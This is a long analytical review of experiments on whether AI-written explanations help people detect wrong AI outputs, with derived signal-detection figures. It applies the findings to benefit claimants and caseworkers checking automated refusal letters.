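Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, five per article, to questions such as where the study took place and what it found. The AI's original answers were all accurate, so the researchers prompted it to write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers people checked. For an article about a Scottish grouse, one wrong answer gave the study's location as Alberta.

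The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group got the full article, the second got the three passages that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the third got an explanation from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer.

Accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The three groups were about equally confident. People with explanations were the fastest, taking 25 seconds to make a correct judgement, compared with 33 for passages and 46 for the full article. They also found the task less demanding and their support more useful than people with the full article did. Based on these results, an organisation would probably choose the explanations.

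The acceptance rates were much further apart, at 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. Together with accuracy, they are enough to work out how many errors each group caught. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *A* the accuracy, *P* the acceptance rate and *D* the error detection rate. Accuracy counts the right answers accepted plus the wrong answers rejected. Acceptance counts the same right answers plus the wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers:

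*A* − *P* = *wD* − *w*(1 − *D*), so *D* = ½ + (*A* − *P*) / 2*w*

For the explanation group, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 40%. The formula also provides a quick test for other studies, because readers whose acceptance rate is higher than their accuracy missed more than half of the wrong outputs.

The first two columns of figures in the table are from Irons and colleagues. The rest are calculated from those two columns, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

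| Support | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | Wrong answers rejected (derived) | Right answers accepted (derived) | d′ (derived) | c (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 98% | 1.8 | −1.2 |

If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people with explanations would miss about 18 of the errors, compared with 8 for people with the full article. But they would reject only 1 right answer instead of 6, so the two groups' overall accuracy looks similar. Irons and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers separately, and their results fit these derived figures. The explanation group did worse than the full-article group by 1.18 standard deviations and worse than the passage group by 1.78, both very large differences.

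The derived sensitivities are surprisingly close. It seems that explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, as one would expect if the explanations argue for both. This conclusion is tentative because the figures are group averages and z changes quickly when acceptance rates are near 100%. If the explanation group had accepted 97% of right answers rather than 98%, its d′ would be 1.6.

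In this experiment, the explanation replaced the article, so people in that group had nothing to check it against. The result is therefore little evidence about the effect of adding an explanation to a file that the reader can still open. Also, although the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, some of its explanations revealed that the answer was wrong, and the researchers left these in. Part of the 40% rejection rate may therefore come from people following the explanation. If a fifth of the explanations for wrong answers revealed the error, and everyone followed those, people rejected only about a quarter of the other wrong answers.

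The difference in accuracy between the groups also depended on the type of question. It was not significant for short facts such as a location, but it was larger for lists and summaries, which take more work to check. The explanations came from a small open-weight model. Newer models might more often refuse to defend a wrong answer, or might defend it more persuasively.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern with a different task. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more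 about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds shifted just as much. Here c measures willingness to say a theme is present, not willingness to accept the AI's advice. People working alone were very reluctant to say so, so a lower threshold was not necessarily worse. But it changed which mistakes people made, and accuracy alone would not have shown that.

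### When errors are rare

Few agencies would knowingly use a system that is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose only 2% of the answers in the CSIRO experiment were wrong, and each of the three groups accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Accuracy would be about 90% with the full article, 84% with passages and 97% with explanations, so the group that caught the fewest errors would now have the highest accuracy. The explanation group would be more accurate than the full-article group whenever fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong.

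If 20 out of 1,000 answers were wrong, readers with the full article would reject about 15 of them, along with 90 right answers, so only one objection in seven would be justified. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends that tests for rare errors report missed errors, false alerts and the work of investigating them, because overall accuracy can hide all three.

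Whether 90 needless objections are too many depends on what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is

β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stake in right outputs ÷ stake in wrong outputs)

The stake is how much better it is to handle an output correctly than incorrectly. The reader should reject an output when the evidence is more than β* times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. When 2% of outputs are wrong and the stakes are the same for right and wrong outputs, β* is 49, so a vague suspicion isn't enough. If wrongly losing the benefit is 49 times as bad as making a needless phone call, β* falls to 1 at the same error rate, and the claimant should object whenever the evidence favours an error. The woman who earns £240 and reads that she earns £2,400 should object in both cases.

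People's habits change with the error rate. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. A majority vote among seven students did not help, because voting makes results worse when most individuals are wrong. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for targets with the help of a mock AI that drew boxes around them. They accepted a box around the wrong thing more often when the AI was more accurate. An experiment in which 30% of outputs are wrong therefore probably overstates the share of errors people would catch in a system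 that seldom fails.

### What a test of third parties would need

Participants in the CSIRO experiment were in the position of users. They knew little about the subject, lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, and could object by clicking a cross. To find out whether reasons help a claimant, researchers would have to change all three conditions.

Participants would need private knowledge of the case. Irons and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people would rely on the support, whereas a claimant already knows her income and who lives with her. *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* shows that this knowledge can be useful. Of 445 patients, 79 (17.8%) had noticed errors in their own health records, including wrong diagnoses and medications. The survey does not show how many of the records contained errors, so 17.8% is not an error detection rate.

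Participants would also need a stake in the result, which affects the kinds of errors people look for. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The work clearly deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the proposed mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the right one if the proposal was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. When it was too high, the label made no significant difference. A student who deserved 8 would have had a strong reason to object, while one who deserved 2 would probably have kept quiet. A test of affected people should therefore count errors against them separately from errors in their favour.

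Researchers would need to give participants a way to complain that takes some effort to use. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions, a person has to know that a decision was made and that they can contest it, and then needs a way to reach a review. Researchers could first ask participants privately whether they think the decision is wrong, to test whether they recognise the fault, and then see who complains, to test whether they act on it. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have used the support, which was reasonable for their purposes, but a test of letters would have to include people who never read the reasons.

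Finally, researchers would need to know which decisions were wrong, including those that nobody contested. Suppose an agency receives ten appeals and all ten succeed, but a review of every refusal finds that 50 were wrong, including those ten. Claimants caught only 20% of the errors, even though every appeal succeeded. The test must also include correct decisions, because otherwise a participant who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

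An experiment could meet all four requirements without refusing anyone a real benefit. Participants would supply details of their own income and household, and a system would decide whether they qualified for a bonus payment. The researchers would plant errors in some of the decisions. Some refusal letters would give no reasons, some would give the real grounds, and others would contain official-sounding text with no useful information. The legitimation effect would show up as wrongly refused participants objecting less after the empty text than after no reasons. Auditors would need a separate test, in which they received many files from a system with a planted defect.

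## When explanations make wrong outputs more convincing

In the CSIRO experiment, the explanation replaced the source article, so people may have missed errors because they had nothing to check the answers against. To test whether explanations persuade people, researchers have to give everyone the same material and show an explanation to only some of them.

Raising acceptance was an early goal of the field. Research on explainable AI took its modern form around a 2016 programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes users' trust as that programme's central objective. An explanation that makes people accept more outputs, both right and wrong, meets this objective even if it lets more mistakes through.

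### Apartment prices and chest X-rays

In a series of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's prediction and its formula, including how much it added for each bathroom, while others saw the same prediction without the formula. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely.

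The model put far too high a price on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see its formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked how odd the apartment was. The formula made the error harder to catch even though it was a completely faithful explanation, since it was the model itself.

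Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. They deliberately biased some of the AI models. One, for example, leaned towards diagnosing pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanation was a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. For a biased model, it often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

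Clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A biased model's predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 when the predictions came with overlays. The overlays neither harmed nor noticeably helped accuracy here, even though they showed trained readers that something was wrong.

These explanations were formulas and pictures. A language model can instead write an argument for its answer, and most of the recent experiments are about such arguments.

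### Exam problems that readers could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow a solution but rarely produce one. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

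There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace instead, which is closer to what the big AI companies show their users. The last two groups saw explanations by a different model. One group saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

The acceptance rates in the table are from Palod and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates. As before, d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting.

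| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (derived) | c (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read traces were as accurate as people who read for-and-against explanations, and as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with people who saw no explanation, trace readers accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only for-and-against explanations help people tell right answers from wrong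 ones.

The paper's main measure has the same problem. It defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For one-sided explanations this is 58.0 / (74.0 + 58.0), or 43.9%. The introduction states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the group with no explanation had the highest rate, at 47.3%. A footnote suggests that people in this group knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the other groups learned something useful from the explanations.

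The experiment is also too small to settle much. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even a 7-point gap between two groups could easily be chance, and acceptance of wrong answers was less than 4 points higher with one-sided explanations than with no explanation. The apparent benefit of traces is uncertain too, because d′ was 0.41 higher with traces than with no explanation, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.26.

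An appendix includes significance tests that allow for differences between people and between questions. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a for-and-against one (p = 0.017). This was the only significant result among four such comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise p to about 0.07. People with no explanation were also less accurate overall than people who read both sides (p = 0.032). None of the tests compares traces or one-sided explanations with no explanation, which is the comparison needed to support the claim about persuasion.

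There is some evidence that people accept more wrong answers when they see only arguments for an answer than when they also see arguments against it. The arguments against can be quite generic. For one correct answer, they included a warning that someone might have made a sign error while integrating. Perhaps just reminding readers that the answer could be wrong helps.

Traces may have helped because some were visibly bad. Readers said 43.5% of the traces did not help them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted only 35.6% of the answers that came with those traces, and most of those answers were wrong. A tidy summary could hide this warning sign, although the difference between traces and summaries in this experiment could easily be due to chance.

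### When readers have the facts in front of them

The exam readers had little to check the answers against, but the 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) had the same facts as the model. They predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants learned the right answer after each of the 20 cases.

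Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), but people followed the model's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). When Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis and reported no significance test for it.

Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model is right in 70% of cases and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, because most of the advice is good. An experiment of this size could easily miss a change that small. Explanations may have made people worse at spotting errors, as the separate analysis suggests, or only more willing to follow the model's advice in general.

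*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar trade-off among people making tutoring decisions with a system that was right 80% of the time. Written reasoning made people less likely to reject the system's suggestions, whether they were correct or incorrect.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a real global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or reject the entry, and some also saw its written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Those who saw the reasons did not make better decisions than those who saw only the recommendation.

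In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, evaluators followed GPT-4's rejections on factual criteria about equally often with and without reasons. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgement, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators. People seem to have relied most on the reasons when those reasons were hardest to check.

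Some of those rejections were mistakes. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, in the trade magazine iStart, quotes a later account of the experiment, which found that explained rejections led to "substantially increasing false negatives". iStart compares the decisions with those of an expert panel, so this means that evaluators rejected more entries the panel would have kept. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, from the consultancy Okoone, adds that four experts set the standard and that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons. If so, the reasons affected which recommendations evaluators followed more than how many they followed.

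The accounts disagree about whether the explained recommendations helped. The 2025 paper reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help did better than evaluators working alone. Okoone reports that the bare recommendations brought people closer to the experts' view and that adding reasons cancelled the gain. In both accounts, the reasons did not improve on the bare recommendation. The experts' view is also only a benchmark, since nobody knows which rejected projects would have succeeded.

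A German experiment gave participants a much better chance of catching errors. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were about right, and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each qualification had counted for or against the applicant.

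The researchers designed the charts for the wrong scores so that a careful reader could catch the error. In one chart, the applicant's final grade counted heavily against her and her English slightly against her, although her CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. But people with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them (p = 0.003). The charts made no significant difference for the accurate scores.

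The effect was small. People moved about 27 points on average away from a wrong score on a 0–100 scale, and the correlation Hunsicker and colleagues report implies that the charts reduced this by about 3 points. Most people were therefore correcting the algorithm with or without a chart. The analysis was exploratory, although the researchers had written beforehand that explanations might convince people instead of helping them understand. The result is still notable because the evidence of the error was on the same page.

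Explanations may help when they contain useful facts. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) asked 406 people, including professional journalists, to judge news items with the help of a truthfulness rating that they believed came from an AI. One group also saw reasons in ordinary prose, based on the work of human fact-checkers and outside sources. This group had the highest median accuracy, though its members' results also varied the most. Schmitt and colleagues report no significance test for the difference and conclude that explanations do not consistently improve performance. Since humans wrote the reasons, the experiment shows roughly what a very good explanation might do.

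### Why people find them convincing

One possible cause is fluency. In the exam experiment, readers said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after seeing only the question and the answer, so they contained none of the AI's reasoning.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that reasoning traces contain phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which people associate with careful thought. They argue that this makes a system seem able to reason, but that people will defer to it only if they also think it knows more than they do. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the finding by Goulas and colleagues that teachers corrected a harsh mark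 less when it carried an AI label. The teachers were given no explanation for the mark, and their beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the effect.

More persuasive wording does not necessarily persuade more people. Marusich and colleagues expected people to follow the model most when its explanation was extremely persuasive, but the effect seemed to weaken at that level, perhaps because the exaggerated language made readers wary. The neutral explanations had the clearest effect, and a letter from a benefits agency would normally be neutral too.

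People may also treat consistency as proof that an output is correct. In the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Consistency can be a sign of care in a human expert, but a language model writes a recommendation and the reasons for it by the same process, so they will usually agree even if both are wrong. For example, a refusal letter based on an incorrect income of £2,400 can still be consistent throughout.

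Third, an explanation may lead people to do less work themselves. In the fact-checking experiment, 20.3% of the people who saw only the rating asked for more information about how the AI had reached it, compared with 8.3% of those who were given reasons in prose. The difference is natural, since the second group already had an explanation. It could still matter for a claimant, because mistakes often come to light when someone asks the agency a question.

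Hunsicker and colleagues found something similar. People with charts felt they understood the algorithm better, rating their understanding 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.58 for people without charts. But they were no more surprised by the wrong scores, which they should have been if they had compared the charts with the CVs.

Other evidence on effort is mixed. In the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators who clicked around more when the AI rejected an entry on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it gave reasons. Checking may have led them to disagree, or they may have checked because they already disagreed. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people took longer to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation, so they were not just reading the text and clicking "accept". Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they make an answer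 easier to verify, which would explain why extra reading time alone achieves little.

### Reasons with nothing in them

All of these explanations had some content, so people may have been responding to that content. The legitimation effect comes from the mere presence of reasons. In the classic 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some with an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

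When the person wanted to copy 5 pages, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. People usually quote this result. But when the person wanted to copy 20 pages, only 24% agreed without a reason, the empty reason made no difference, and the real reason raised agreement to 42%. People seem to have accepted an empty reason when the favour was small and paid more attention to the reason when it was larger.

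If the same is true of official letters, "we refused your claim because you do not meet the criteria" might satisfy someone who has lost a small discount but not someone who has lost her rent money. A photocopier experiment with 120 people is limited evidence, but it does weaken the assumption that empty reasons will satisfy everyone.

Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on an app that recommends food. Thirty people, ten in each group, got real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but the experiment was small enough to have missed a sizeable difference, and it didn't measure whether people caught mistakes. Palod and colleagues cite a related finding by Sharma and colleagues (2024), whose participants trusted answers with unfaithful explanations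 as much as answers with genuine ones, at least when they saw only one kind.

Perceived fairness is closer to what a claimant would feel about a refusal, and explanations can raise or lower it. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm divided goods among people according to their stated preferences. Explaining how those preferences led to the result made some people think the division was fairer and others think it was less fair. Letting the group change the division made it seem fairer to all of them. The result affected these participants, if only slightly, and they knew what they wanted. Seeing the reasons gave some of them grounds to object.

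In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied how perceived fairness relates to catching errors. Participants read short biographies and decided what each person's job was. They also saw an AI's recommendation and the words that had influenced it. They tended to see the system as fairer and follow it when those words seemed relevant to the job, and to see it as less fair and overrule it when the words revealed the person's gender. They were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in either case. People could therefore accept a biased system because the words it relies on merely look relevant.

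*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. In its experiment, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. The paper concludes that the explanations made decisions fairer. But decisions can become fairer without becoming more accurate, so this does not mean that people caught more wrong recommendations.

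### From users to claimants

Nearly all the people in these experiments were users who judged exam answers, other people's job applications or strangers' incomes, and had no private knowledge of the case. The findings therefore apply most directly to the caseworker who decides whether to follow the system's recommendation.

This affects claimants indirectly, because any error the caseworker misses ends up in a letter. Suppose a system wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims. Without explanations, the caseworker catches 50 of these errors, and a fifth of the other 50 claimants get the refusal corrected, which leaves 40 errors. Now suppose the agency shows the explanation to the caseworker and includes it in the letter. If the caseworker then catches only 40 errors, claimants have to get 20 of the other 60 corrected, or a third, to keep the remaining errors at 40.

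A claimant may well do better than the people in these experiments, because she has money at stake and knows her own circumstances. But the exam experiment weakly suggests that an explanation could lead someone to abandon a correct belief. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they were 80.0% accurate with no explanation, 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with a for-and-against explanation. When they could not solve the problem, they were 46.7% accurate with no explanation, 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with a for-and-against explanation. Few people claimed to know the answers, so these differences may be due to chance.

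Knowing a physics formula is also different from knowing your own income. A woman who earns £240 is unlikely to believe a letter that puts her income at £2,400, however well written. MIT Solve's applicants would have made good test subjects, because each knew their project far better than any evaluator did. But in *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve reports that it has only begun to explore using the AI's reasons in feedback to applicants and is not ready to do so with confidence.

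The claimant who lives with her sister is more like the exam readers. She knows her household, but the agency misapplied the rule on couples, which she has never read. She can't check a fluent paragraph about that rule, just as they couldn't check a page of integrals.

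## What makes a stated reason checkable, and whether readers check

The claimant who lives with her sister could find the agency's mistake if its letter quoted the legal definition of a couple as two people who are married or who live together as if they were. She would know that this does not describe her and her sister, without learning the rest of benefits law. The quotation makes the reason checkable because comparing the definition with her own household takes much less work than deciding the claim again.

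### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve users' decisions only to the extent that they let users verify the answer.

1. Someone who takes advice from an AI benefits by accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so she has to tell which kind she has in front of her.
2. If she can only tell by solving the problem herself, the advice saves her nothing, and her one alternative is to trust it blindly.
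3. An explanation gives her a better option if it makes checking the answer cheaper than solving the problem.
4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which seldom settles whether the answer is right.

They conclude that most explanations do not help people decide. The first three premises are close to common sense, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth.

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and marks the path. The marked path is a useful explanation because tracing it takes seconds, while finding one could mean trying dozens of dead ends. Tracing the path can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it, because even if the path runs through a wall, there may be another way out. Whether a path is useful also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the reader wants to know which is nearest, a path to one of them is little use. Fok and Weld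 expect that she would need the shortest path to each.

Suppose an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights the region that influenced it most. If that region is outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. If it is inside, she knows which part of the lung the diagnosis relied on, but she still has to read the scan to know whether there is a tumour.

The highlight can also mislead the doctor in two ways. The AI may be wrong for a credible reason, such as a scar that looks like a tumour. Or it may be right for a bad reason, if the patient has cancer but the model reacted to a mark left by the scanner. A doctor who rejects the AI's diagnosis because of the bad reason makes a mistake, and one who realises the diagnosis could still be right has to diagnose the patient herself.

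A right answer with a wrong reason is less of a problem for a court than for a doctor. A doctor wants to know whether the patient has cancer, but a court reviewing an agency asks whether the agency's stated grounds are sound. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court could reject the Commission's ground without knowing whether the result was right. A wrong answer with a credible reason is hard for anyone to catch.

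People may be able to check one explanation but not another in the same format. If a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, readers can confirm his birthplace from that sentence alone. But they can't tell from highlighted praise in a film review whether the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld support the fourth premise with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in 5 of them, and in all 5 the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only 3 of the other 24, and in those 3 the pair also did better than either alone when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The split may look neater than it should, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after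 the results were known, and it's easy to see an explanation as verifiable once it has worked.

How cheap does checking have to be? Let *S* be the cost of solving the problem, *V* the cost of checking an answer, and *a* the share of the AI's answers that are right. If every check gives a clear result, a reader who checks first pays *V* each time and *S* only when the answer turns out to be wrong:

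average cost = *V* + (1 − *a*)*S*

This is less than *S* whenever *V* is less than *aS*. If solving takes 10 minutes and the AI is right 70% of the time, checking saves time as long as it takes under 7 minutes. Some answers can't be checked when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

After finding the mistake, a claimant also has to convince the agency. Fok and Weld borrow an idea from research on how groups solve problems. One member can demonstrate the right answer to the others under four conditions: the group shares the same concepts, it has enough information, the others can recognise a right answer they could not have found, and the member who has the answer also has the ability, motivation and time to show them. A payslip for £240 easily meets the first three.

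More controversially, Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation is verifiable than that it is faithful. For example, someone might guess the answer to a maths problem and then write a proof. Others can check the proof even though it isn't how she got the answer. Their argument is less convincing for official decisions, because a claimant who disproves the stated reason may still fail to change the decision if the agency's real reason was something else.

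### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

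The acceptance rates in the table are from Kim and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (derived) | c (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

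A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. They did so because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Sources made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But people who got both explanations and sources accepted nearly as many wrong answers as people who got neither.

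Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer appeared on its own, 65% of people wanted to ask one, compared with 47% when it came with sources and 28% when it came with an explanation.

Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those without links. Since only a quarter opened a source, opening them accounts for about 3 of the 8 percentage points by which links raised the error detection rate. It is unclear why people who had links but didn't open them also did better than those without links. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were generally accurate.

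Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. A contradiction like this is about as easy to check as a reason can be, because the reader needs no outside information. Yet people accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too.

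### Source text beside the explanation

The CSIRO experiment left open what happens when people get an explanation as well as the source text. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this with an early version of ChatGPT in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people, in groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be misleading. One group saw ChatGPT's explanation, another saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw both.

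Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, but people with explanations took one minute per claim, while those with passages took two and a half. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those with passages, 43% for those with both, and 49% for those with no help. So the passages seem to have protected people from the bad explanations without helping them much with these claims, which were probably harder than the rest. Adding the explanation to the passages may have made people worse at catching errors, but with 16 people per group, the drop from 54% to 43% could easily be chance.

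When people who had only an explanation caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so readers can probably rely on this clue less often now.

People were more willing to check in a more recent experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). It asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away, in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, just 45 of 308 people, or 15%, opened a source every time they had the chance.

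Easier access to the evidence is one likely cause, although the tasks also differed in other ways. A benefits agency could provide similar access by printing the payslip entry in the letter instead of inviting the claimant to request her file.

Explanations reduced checking. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who got an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who got an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. But people who got explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The rates were 35.5% with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. People may have skipped the documents mostly when they didn't need them. Rejecting a verdict also took much less effort than an appeal does, because the researchers let participants choose "do more research",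 which committed them to nothing.

### Arguments for and against

If readers won't look for the weaknesses in an answer, the system could point them out. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people seemed to accept fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Si and colleagues found a larger effect. When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against the claim were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the ordinary explanation. When the ordinary explanation was right, though, showing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for the wrong side. If these rates hold generally, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time.

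*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a legal task. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and say why it is illegal. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany an imitation social media feed with two illegal posts and asked them to pick the provision of German law that each post broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one provision highlighted with a reason for choosing it, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions.

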